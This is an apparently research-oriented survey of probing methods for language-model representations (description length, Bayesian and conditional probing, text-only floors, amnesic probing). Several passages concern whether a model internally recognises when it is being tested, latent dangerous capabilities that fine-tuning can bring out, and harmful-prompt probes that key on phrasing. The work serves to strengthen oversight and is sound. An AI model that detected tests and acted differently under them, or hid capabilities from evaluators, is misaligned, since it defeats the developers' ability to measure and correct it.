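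When d = 100 and α = 0.1, a probe given the noisy label can do no better than predict that label, which gives 90% accuracy and takes 0.47 bits per label to encode, however much data there is. A probe given the raw bits gets an equation about s from each labelled example. If it solves these equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations, a new label takes 1 bit to encode when the earlier equations don't determine it and 0 bits when they do. Since 100 independent equations determine s, the total is at most 100 bits.

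| Labels sent | Noisy label: total bits | Raw bits: total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | about 99 |
| 1,000 | 469 | 100 |

The totals cross at about 213 labels. Someone who stopped at 100 labels would have saved about 1 bit with the raw strings and might well have concluded that the strings contain no information about the label, even though they determine it completely.

Real representations change places too. Whitney and colleagues measured description length, here in nats, for parts of speech in ELMo:

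| Labelled words | Embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,648 | 65,469 |

With 461 words, the embeddings have the shortest code, and with 474,838 they have by far the longest.

Whitney and colleagues therefore fix the goal and measure what it costs to reach it. The experimenter chooses a tolerance ε, the loss at which the task counts as solved. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that gets the probe there:

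εSC = min{n : L(n) ≤ ε}

The surplus description length (SDL) adds up the loss above the tolerance along the way:

SDL = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

In the parity example, the noisy label cannot meet a tolerance of 0.1 bits, so both measures are infinite for it. The raw bits meet that tolerance with about 103 examples and a surplus of about 90 bits. If the tolerance is 0.5 bits, the noisy label meets it almost immediately and is the better representation. The ranking still depends on the choice of tolerance, but the experimenter now has to state that choice explicitly.

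These measures also give a sensible result when data is limited. With a tolerance of 0.1 nats, ELMo's layer 1 needed 237,967 words and layer 2 needed the full 474,838. The embeddings did not reach that tolerance even with the full set, so their result is "more than 474,838". With only 461 words, the result for all three is "more than 461", which describes a failed probe much better than "absent" does.

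### Information for a reader who is still learning

Usable information, or V-information, credits a reader with the best probe in a family, however many examples it would take to find that probe. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, consider a reader who has to learn from a given dataset. The reader starts with a prior over probes and updates it on N labelled examples, written d_N. The Bayesian mutual information is

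I_θ(R→T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

Both terms are cross-entropies. Each is the average negative log probability that the reader assigns to the labels that actually occur, so confidence alone doesn't lower it.

Like V-information, Bayesian information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so a network can increase it by processing a text. It can also be negative, which V-information cannot be. Suppose T and R are two independent fair coins, but the reader's prior gives them a 2/3 chance of matching. Without R, the reader gives each side of T 50% and loses 1 bit per guess. After seeing R, it loses 0.585 bits when the coins match and 1.585 when they don't, or 1.085 on average. The Bayesian information is 1 − 1.085 = −0.085 bits, because seeing R makes the reader's predictions worse.

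Pimentel and Cotterell found the same effect with real representations. They trained probes on amounts of data ranging from one example to a whole annotated corpus, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. With little data for labelling grammatical relations, vectors from BERT and similar models gave negative information because the probes overfitted. The simpler, fixed word vectors of fastText did not have this problem. On English parts of speech, vectors drawn at random for each word were far harder to learn from than fastText, but slowly caught up as the data grew.

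As N goes to infinity, Bayesian information converges under suitable conditions to V-information, or to ordinary mutual information if the reader's family contains the true distribution. Pimentel and Cotterell consider this an advantage over description length and SDL, because they argue that both of those grow without limit.

Whether SDL is finite depends on the tolerance. After training on n examples, a probe with k weights typically has a loss that exceeds the best achievable loss by an amount proportional to k/n. The sum of 1/n over all n is infinite, although it grows very slowly, so SDL diverges if the tolerance is exactly the best achievable loss. With any higher tolerance, SDL is finite because the sum stops growing once the probe's loss falls to the tolerance.

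Bayesian information and the online code are closely related. Suppose Alice updates the code after every label, and compares it with a code that learns only the class frequencies. On average, the activations then save her

L(T) − L(T|R) = Σ I_θ(R→T | d_n), with n running from 0 to N − 1

The total saving in description length is therefore a sum over all stages of the probe's training, including any early stages when using the activations made the description longer.

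### What absence means on this measure

A concept is absent in the sense of description length if the activations save nothing over coding the labels by class frequency:

L_A(T|R) ≥ n·H(T)

The subscript A is the learner, including the probe's architecture and training procedure. A claim that a concept is absent should specify both A and the number of labelled examples, n. For example, it should say "this learner saved no bits on 2,000 labelled conversations from layer 20" rather than "this concept is absent at layer 20".

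A probe's description length has to be compared with that of a code based on class frequencies. If one conversation in ten is a test, a probe that ignored the activations and always gave "test" a probability of 10% would still need less than half as many bits as the uniform code.

More data can overturn the claim. Suppose the developer's probe learns slowly:

| Labels sent | Bits per label | Cost of block | Total so far | Saving so far |
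|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0% |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.9 | 1,800 | 3,800 | 5% |
| 4,001–10,000 | 0.3 | 1,800 | 5,600 | 44% |

By this definition, the concept is absent after 2,000 conversations, about as many as Devbunova used, but clearly present after 10,000, even though the model hasn't changed. Similarly, Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks beat the most-common-tag baseline only when the probe had plenty of data.

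Using a different learner can also overturn the claim. In the parity example, if s selects at least two bits, a logistic probe on the raw bits cannot shorten the description of the labels with any amount of data, for the same reason that it fails on XOR. Gaussian elimination can recover s from about a hundred examples.

Even the total can mislead, because it includes the probe's early mistakes. Suppose a large probe overfits at first, and the developer sends 1,000 balanced labels in blocks ending at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The first block takes 1 bit per label, and the next three take 2.0, 1.5 and 0.6. The total is 100 + 200 + 300 + 360 = 960 bits, only 4% below the 1,000 bits needed without a probe. But a calibrated probe with a loss of 0.6 bits is right about 85% of the time, so by the end it has clearly found information about the labels. Anyone claiming that a concept is absent should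 therefore report the loss on the last block along with the total, and preferably the whole loss curve.

### Two recent uses

Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, applied online codes to a model that forecasts time series. They fed it pure sine waves between 2 and 250 Hz and trained linear probes on its decoder layers to tell frequency bands apart. They also ran a control with random labels, which a sound probe should fail to compress. The score is the space saving,

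1 − L / L_uniform

According to Pagani and colleagues, a space saving near zero indicates that the representations "do not encode exploitable information about the target labels". They chose this score because raw code lengths depend on the number of examples, which makes different datasets hard to compare. Dividing by the length of the uniform code puts datasets on a common scale, but the score still depends on the number of examples. In the slow learner's table above, the space saving rises from 0% to 44% as the dataset grows from 2,000 to 10,000 conversations. A value near zero would be better described as "no information that this probe could exploit after this many examples".

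A low score at one layer can mislead, as a study of gender in text encoders shows. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used 396,347 short biographies to measure how well each layer of models such as BERT and RoBERTa compresses the gender of the person described. They compared the results with those from randomly initialized copies of the models.

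In every model, compression of gender fell through the layers until, near the end, the random copy compressed it notably better than the trained network did. Compression then rose again and was highest in the final layer. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count a layer as biased only if it beats the random copy by some margin, so they would count the layer at the low point as free of gender bias.

They suggest that the models abstract away from gender and later reintroduce it. But the data-processing inequality implies that later layers cannot restore information that earlier ones have lost. The information must still have been there at the low point, either in a form that was harder for the probe to learn or at token positions that the probe did not read.

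Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also tested methods for removing bias. Some of these methods made the model's outputs less biased but made gender easier to extract from its representations.

### Latent and absent capabilities

The same accounting works when the learner is the language model itself. Suppose a model fails a test of some dangerous skill. It may lack the skill, or it may have it and need only a little fine-tuning to show it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the two cases can look identical before fine-tuning. To separate them, they define the excess description length

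EDL = L_online − n·L_test

where L_online is the cost of sending the n training labels with the model as it learns, and L_test is the final model's loss per label on new data. EDL resembles SDL, but it uses the loss that the model actually reached, so nobody has to choose a tolerance or know the best possible loss. It measures how much the model has absorbed from the training labels that also helps with new ones.

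Suppose the developer fine-tunes four models on 1,000 yes-or-no questions that require the skill:

| Model | Loss per label | L_online | n·L_test | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already shows the skill | 0.1 throughout | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Has it, but doesn't show it | 1.0 for 10 labels, then 0.1 | 109 | 100 | 9 |
| Learns it from the data | as for layer 10 above | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Learns nothing | 1.0 throughout | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

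Like a low epiplexity, an EDL of zero therefore has two opposite explanations, and the final loss shows which one applies. Donoway and colleagues prove that randomly drawn labels give an expected EDL of zero, so a clearly positive value means the model found some real structure.

*Bits That Count* (2026) measured EDL in language models of several families and sizes, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Bringing out a skill that a model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to produce much of the model's best performance.

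A model that learns nothing from 1,000 examples may still learn from more. Donoway and colleagues describe a task made up of separate pieces of knowledge, all of which the learner must see before it can generalize. With 100 equally common pieces, the learner needs 519 examples on average to see them all. After 200 examples, about 13 pieces are still missing. A developer who stopped there could mistake a gap in the training data for a limit of the model.

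## Baselines, floors and ceilings for a probe score

To interpret the score of a probe that detects tests, the developer needs to know how accurately tests can be detected from simple inputs and from the full input. A probe with 90% accuracy has shown little if counting words also gives 90%. If even an ideal reader of the text would be right only 72% of the time, a probe with 70% accuracy may have found nearly everything there is to find. Most work on probes has looked for the lower of these two reference points.

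### What context adds to a word

Pimentel and colleagues made a baseline by deliberately throwing away part of the representation. They call a function c that does this a control function. Theirs takes BERT's vector for a word in a sentence, works out which word it was, and looks up a fixed vector for that word, such as its fastText vector. This removes the influence of the rest of the sentence. The gain is the information lost on the way:

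G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

By the data-processing inequality, it cannot be negative.

To estimate the gain, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks on each kind of vector, kept the best, and subtracted one cross-entropy from the other. These are some of their 2020 results for parts of speech in multilingual BERT, in bits:

| Language | Uncertainty about the tag | Left after fastText | Left after BERT | Estimated gain |
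|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

(The gains come from unrounded figures.) In English, the word alone settles almost 90% of the uncertainty, and context adds 0.16 bits. In Basque, BERT's vectors seem to contain less than the fixed vectors, which is impossible. The explanation lies in the probes:

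estimated gain = G + KL(fastText probe) − KL(BERT probe)

where KL is again the penalty for imperfect probabilities. Since G is at least zero, the BERT probe in Basque must have fallen short of its ideal by at least 0.06 bits more than the fastText probe did. The negative number is a fact about the estimator, and anyone who took it as evidence that BERT ignores context in Basque would be wrong. The English figure has the same weakness, because a badly trained fastText probe would inflate it.

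Pimentel and Cotterell later wrote that this analysis had not properly accounted for the amount of data. But training set size alone can't explain the differences in gain between languages. Marathi had about 3,000 training words and a gain of 0.14 bits, while Finnish had over 160,000 and a gain of −0.06.

We would learn little about BERT even from an exact value for the gain. Pimentel and colleagues point out that if BERT is lossless, the gain equals the information a sentence provides about a word's tag beyond what the word itself provides, which is a property of the language. Context matters more for grammatical relations, such as subject and object, for which the estimated gain was positive in all eleven languages, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 in English.

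### When a representation loses to its baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score can hide information even when both probes do as well as their inputs allow. Hewitt gives the example of a four-word sentence in which "record" appears both as a noun and as a verb. The baseline, a probe on fixed word vectors, has to give both uses of "record" the same tag, so it gets three of the four words right, or 75%. A second representation encodes a word's part of speech only when it differs from that word's usual one, and is a vector of zeros otherwise. A probe on it gets 25%. Subtracting the baseline's score gives −50 points, although the second representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

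Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give the baseline to both probes. One probe reads the baseline B joined to the representation R, and the other reads B joined to a vector of zeros:

conditional gain = Perf([B;R]) − Perf([B;0])

In the example, the two sources together give 100%, so the conditional gain is 25 points. If the score is negative cross-entropy, the method estimates a conditional form of usable information, H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B,R). An unrestricted probe wouldn't need this correction because it could work out the word from BERT's vector, but a linear probe on a deep layer may not be able to.

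Hewitt and colleagues tried both comparisons on ELMo, with linear probes and ELMo's own embedding layer as the baseline. The results are in bits:

| Property | Ordinary, layer 1 | Ordinary, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
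| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, conditioning halves the difference between the layers. Hewitt and Liang suspected that layer 1 did better because it makes word identity easier to access, and this seems to explain about half of its lead. The fall from 0.18 to 0.17 for sentiment must be an estimation error, because an extra input can't make the best probe's predictions worse.

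The difference was larger in RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer from 2019. On the ordinary comparison, information about parts of speech decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part the embeddings supply decays, while the part not already available in them persists much deeper into the network. Someone who relied on the ordinary comparison might have concluded that deep layers lose grammatical information, when they mostly lose easy access to the word's identity. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

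### Baselines made from the text

For a label that applies to a whole prompt, such as "test" or "harmful request", the obvious baseline is a simple classifier that uses only the text, not the model's activations. This baseline can be very accurate. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on recent Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to detect malicious prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. Naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

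Similar scores don't prove that the probe relies on the same cues as the word counter, so Wang and colleagues tested this separately. They replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless and kept the phrasing, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified 99.5% of the original prompts correctly but only 20.6% of the harmless versions, because it still labeled most of them malicious. When they also changed the phrasing, its accuracy rose to 96.0%.

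In the same study, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B trained on one set of malicious prompts recognized only 0.4% of another set. The probe had probably learned the phrasing of its training set, so this result isn't evidence that the network fails to represent harm. Probes scored nearly perfectly within each dataset, but a classifier based on word counts does almost as well, so those scores aren't evidence that the network represents harm either.

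*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a similarly narrow gap for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, within 0.01 to 0.08 of the activation probes. The paper infers that the activations, particularly in Llama, capture some structure that cannot be recovered from the text alone. A safer conclusion is that this classifier did not recover that structure, because it used only the responses and discarded most of their word order.

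Researchers can also choose data on which the text classifier does badly. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for three dimensions of the capabilities that a query requires, and included 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes got all three dimensions right for 60.45% of these queries, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for three text-only classifiers. A gap that wide shows that the probes found something beyond the wording that those classifiers use.

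### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A text baseline shows where a score starts to mean something, but not how much higher it could have gone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds the upper reference point. The analyst first declares a set of simple inputs O, which is part of the full input S. For a numerical target T, the score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. The reference points are then the best possible scores from O and from S:

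floor = 1 − E[Var(T|O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T|S)] / Var(T)

The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalized score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe can score below the floor, since it isn't guaranteed to do as well as the best predictor that uses O. It can't score above the ceiling, apart from sampling error, because the network computes its activations from S.

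Garg tested the idea on small transformers that learn to do meta-analysis, which means combining several studies of one effect into a single estimate. Each study i reports an effect and a sampling variance σᵢ², the noise due to its limited size. The true effects also vary from study to study, with a variance τ² that the network never sees. The right weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the network has to infer τ² from how widely the reported effects scatter. The probe's target is the logarithm of the total weight:

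T = log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

Here O contains the sampling variances and S adds the reported effects. Because Garg simulated the data, numerical integration gives both reference points exactly. Garg trained the networks on data in which the differences between studies dominated, then tested them on data in which sampling noise did. For the largest network:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
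| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

On the shifted data, even an ideal reader could reach only 0.47, and the probe recovered about the same share of the headroom as before. The first row is therefore not evidence that the representation broke down on unfamiliar data. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading here, because the conditional gain with linear probes fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom for linear probes fell by about as much.

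The error in the network's own estimates rose twelvefold. It went from 3% above the error of an ideal estimator that knows τ² to about twice that estimator's error. Some of this was unavoidable because the network has to infer τ², but Garg did not calculate how much. The stable share therefore shows that the information could still be extracted, but not how well the network used it.

### How headroom disappears

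Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways. In the first, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity, the target hardly depends on the hidden variable. If every σᵢ² is far larger than τ², the total weight is almost the same whatever τ² is, so the sampling variances predict it nearly perfectly and the floor rises to the ceiling. In the second, weak identification, the target does depend on the hidden variable, but that variable can't be inferred from the input, so the ceiling drops. In the meta-analysis, the ceiling fell by 0.36 and the floor rose by only 0.08, so most of the lost headroom came from weak identification.

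The floor for the developer's probe for tests is close to 100% if all the tests are multiple-choice questions and no real conversation is, because format alone separates them. Devbunova's original training data had this problem. Rewriting ordinary requests in an academic tone left the first probe's answers unchanged, so it was apparently responding to the template and not to formal language. In the second training set, format no longer predicted the label, which gave the probe room to score above the floor.

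If all the tests are replays of real conversations, the ceiling is 50%, the same as the floor, so no probe can score above the floor. In the earlier example, where half the tests were replays and the rest contained a telltale phrase, the ceiling is 75%. Searching for the phrase already scores 75%, so no probe can do better than that search.

### Four published probes against a text-only floor

Garg then calculated floors for four well-known claims about what language models represent. The reader in the definition has to be limited here, because a place's name usually determines its coordinates. An ideal reader with a map could find them from the name alone, and the floor would be close to 1. Garg instead used the best score that standard classifiers reach after learning from the probe's own training data. The headroom is then what the network could add through its knowledge or its computation.

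For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. In other cases the true ceiling may be lower, but Garg still sets it to 1, which can only make a positive share too low. The shares are approximate, because a better text classifier would raise the floor and reduce them.

Gurnee and Tegmark had reported in 2024 that Llama-2 represents where places are and when people and works date from. Garg's floor uses only the spelling of each name, as counts of two to four consecutive characters:

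| Target | Spelling floor (R²) | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | Share recovered, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

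Spelling is surprisingly informative about geography. The probes recover most of what spelling doesn't predict at the scale of the world or the United States, but not in New York, where names often include a borough or a number. We can't tell from the scores whether Llama-2 has a map of the city. The comparison also slightly favors spelling, because the published probes are linear, while Garg chose the best of several text classifiers, some of them nonlinear.

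For Othello, the floor is a baseline that uses which player placed each disc and when, but doesn't compute which discs later moves flipped. It gets 80% of squares right. Garg's linear probe for black, white and empty gets 74%, so the original placement of the discs is more than enough to explain its score. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, a linear probe reaches 99% and recovers 92% of the headroom, so the network encodes the effect of the flips. Conditional probing supports both conclusions, since adding the activations to the placement features changed accuracy by −0.1 points for colour and +18 points for "mine" and "yours".

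Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models encode the truth of a statement along one direction. Garg's text classifier scored close to chance on most of their datasets, but 97% to 99% on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller. Probes trained and tested on those statements are therefore weak evidence that a model encodes truth. Transfer between topics is better evidence. When both were trained on the number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text classifier scored 49% and the published probes scored 97%.

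Accuracy fell below chance in some transfer tests. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong because the cues it had learned now pointed to the opposite answer, and the published probe on Llama-2-13B was right only 7% of the time. Garg does not normalize these scores. An accuracy of 7% on a balanced yes-or-no label is not evidence that the concept is absent, since reversing the probe's answers would give 93%.

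The fourth claim, from Chen and colleagues (2024), fared worst. They reported that probes can read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. The floor was 92% to 98%, because the conversations were role-plays written to reflect the attribute and the simulated users' words revealed it. Every probe fell within the floor's margin of error. When the floor is this close to the ceiling, the normalized score is almost meaningless. For education, a probe one point below the floor scores −0.24. Garg concludes that these accuracies cannot establish whether the model has an internal representation of its user.

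### The analyst chooses the reference points

None of these floors is a property of the network. Garg tried three for Othello, each with more information about the moves than the last:

| What the floor knows | Floor for colour | Share recovered, linear probe | Share recovered, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 62% | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Also the last four moves | 66% | 0.24 | 0.68 |
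| Also who placed each disc | 80% | −0.30 | 0.45 |

The linear probe recovers a third of the headroom or none of it, depending on which row is used as the baseline. The result of the recipe study, *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, also depends on the baseline. All its probes beat 65.0%, the score for always giving the most common answer. Only a modest signal remained, at some layers, above 77.4%, the score for a baseline that uses how often the model leaves out each ingredient. The paper rightly prefers the second baseline, because a probe has to beat it to show that it uses any information about the dish.

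The ceiling also depends on the researcher's choices. When Garg estimated it for the meta-analysis with linear regression, it was 0.63 instead of 0.82, and the share recovered on the original data rose from 0.78 to 0.95. Garg recommends fixing the target, the simple inputs and the full input before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several floors when no single floor is the natural choice.

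### A null result needs headroom

If the floor and ceiling are equal, a probe cannot score higher on any network than on the simple inputs, so its failure to do so is not evidence about the network under study.

Even when the ceiling is above the floor, the plain normalized score can make a concept look absent. Hewitt's representation of unusual parts of speech scores 25%, with a floor of 75% and a ceiling of 100%, so its share is (25 − 75)/25, or −200%. In the conditional version, where the probe also receives the baseline, the share is (100 − 75)/25, or 100%. Garg proves that, with ideal probes, the plain score can understate what a representation adds beyond the simple inputs but never overstate it. The plain score is therefore a cautious way to show that a concept is present, but it can wrongly suggest that one is absent, so a developer trying to show absence should use the conditional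 version.

The developer also needs evidence that the ceiling is high enough, which can come from asking capable readers to do the task from the text. Devbunova cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models distinguished test transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for humans. A probe that scores 0.5 on similar transcripts has missed information that other readers can find. To measure how much of that information a word counter would also find, the developer would have to run one on the same transcripts.

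## What the model's own later layers can read and do use

The probes, word counters and people with a transcript discussed so far are all outside the model. The model itself acts only on what its later layers extract from the activations, and those layers have a fixed form and fixed weights.

### A probe shaped like part of the model

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2022) proposes that, to estimate how much information a component could extract from the representations it receives, a probe should have exactly the same form as that component. A linear probe on the final layer meets this requirement because a language model's last step multiplies the final vector by a matrix and applies a softmax. At earlier layers, a linear probe doesn't meet it because the next component is an attention head or an MLP.

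They tried the principle on attention heads, the only parts of a transformer with access to several tokens at once. Given a vector r for each word, a head scores every pair of words and turns the scores into weights:

α_ij = (K r_i)·(Q r_j)

w_ij = exp(α_ij) / Σ_j′ exp(α_ij′)

K and Q are matrices that the head learns. The probe had the same form but started from random K and Q, and Pimentel and colleagues trained it to reproduce a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees. For English, in bits per sentence:

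| Model | Best layer | Attention-head probe | Estimated total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 31.2 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 31.2 | 89% |

The total comes from a deep neural network trained on the same task, so it may be too low and the shares too high. The missing 3.2 bits for BERT mean that the head gives the right tree, on a geometric average, about a ninth of the probability that the deep network gives it. An untrained network with BERT's architecture did not have similarly high shares.

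Earlier probes for sentence structure resembled an attention head whose K and Q are equal. Such a head scores a link between two words the same in both directions, which makes it harder to tell which word depends on which. A probe with this restriction extracted at most 23 bits, so it underestimates what an attention head can extract by about 5 bits.

These figures describe heads with newly trained weights. When Pimentel and colleagues extracted trees from the attention weights of BERT's own heads, no single head's weights strongly resembled a syntax tree, though several heads may each handle part of the tree. Whether BERT uses the information at all remained an open question.

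The principle gives only limited support to absence claims. A head can't use more information than the best K and Q would extract, so that maximum is an upper bound on what the head uses. But a trained probe again gives only a lower bound on the maximum, so the model's own head could extract more than the probe did.

### Three possible readers

Suppose the developer's linear probe fails at layer 20 of a 32-layer model. To say that "the model cannot read the concept there" could refer to any of these readers:

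- the next component, for example an attention head in layer 21, with its present weights
- the frozen rest of the network, which is layers 21 to 32 at every token position
- the rest of the network after someone has retrained it

Only the next component and the frozen remaining layers describe the model as it stands, because retraining layers produces a different model. Since the activations at layer 20 still determine the prompt, enough retraining could probably teach the last twelve layers to detect most tests that are recognizable from their text. That would show what the model could become, and Donoway and colleagues' excess description length is one way to measure how much it would have to learn. The attention-head probe is a small case of retraining, because it copies the form of BERT's attention heads but not their weights.

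The developer can examine the frozen rest with ordinary probes. Let F be the computation from layer 20 to layer 28, and let R₂₀ and R₂₈ be the activations at all positions. A reader that first runs F and then applies a linear probe has the usable information

I_{V∘F}(R₂₀→T) = I_V(F(R₂₀)→T) = I_V(R₂₈→T)

where V∘F is the family of all such combined readers. If a linear probe succeeds at layer 28, the frozen network has made the concept available, even though no linear probe could find it at layer 20. The layers in between may have computed an XOR, for instance. Or the telltale phrase was at position 12, where a last-token probe couldn't see it, and an attention head in layer 24 copied it to the end of the prompt.

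Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT until a linear classifier did hardly better than always naming the most common tag. They then ran the remaining layers as usual and trained new probes on them. These probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal when the erasure was in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points below normal when it was in a deeper layer.

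In those experiments BERT could see each word whose part of speech the probe had to predict, so later layers could probably work out the tag again from the word and its neighbours. Recovery was much worse when BERT saw a blank in place of the word. In that setting, after erasure from the second layer, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag.

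The same paper's recovery experiment is a counterexample to its remark that a model cannot use information if a probe's accuracy is no better than random. At the erased layer, a linear probe can recover almost none of the information, but the frozen layers above it make most of that information linearly readable again, and later computation can then use it.

### Properties that a network encodes without needing them

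A concept that later layers could read may still have no effect on what the model does. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both sentences are in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

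They then froze both networks and trained probes to tell the past tense from the present in new sentences. They did the same for whether the subject or the object is singular. For a network that averages LSTM states over the sentence, the probes' accuracies were:

| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
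| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing gives 50%. Removing any reason to track the property hardly changed how well a probe could extract it.

Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on a large text collection. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still above chance and about the same whether or not tense varied in the training data.

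They also built an artificial task in which the network had to predict whether two strings of a's and b's start with the same letter. They inserted a c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units encoded it less well, so spare capacity probably explains part of the effect.

The design shows that a network can encode a property its task gives it no reason to use. It doesn't quite show that the trained network ignores tense, because nobody changed the encoding of tense to see whether the network's answers changed. The networks were LSTMs and sums of word vectors, so the result doesn't show how common this is in transformers.

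### Removing a property and watching the output

Amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues' method, makes that change. It removes a property from the activations and measures how much worse the model gets at its own task, which for BERT is predicting words. The removal goes as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier W to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the nullspace of W, meaning the directions that W ignores, so that W gets no signal from them.
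3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier scores within one point of always giving the most common label.

The projection also damages the activations in ways unrelated to the property, so a control run removes the same number of random directions. With every word visible, BERT's last layer originally leads to the right word about 94% of the time. The last two columns give the accuracy after each kind of removal:

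| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Random directions | Property's directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

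A probe identifies the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing this information improves word prediction very slightly. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage removal does to word prediction is close to zero.

The table gives little support for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT needs grammatical relations to predict words. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 of them at random harms its predictions almost as much as removing the information about grammatical relations. In a second experiment, BERT guessed hidden words with 57% accuracy, and both kinds of removal reduced this to 4.67%. By the paper's own rule, there is no evidence that a model uses a property if random removal does as much damage as removing that property.

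The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is much stronger, because its errors were the kind a network should make when it has lost track of them. Removing the twelve tags cut accuracy on hidden conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on hidden determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but on hidden nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it.

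The finding that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries applies only to its last layer, on a task where it can see the word and mostly has to repeat it. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing information about where phrases end lowered its score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did more harm than removing them elsewhere, so BERT may already have used them before the last layer.

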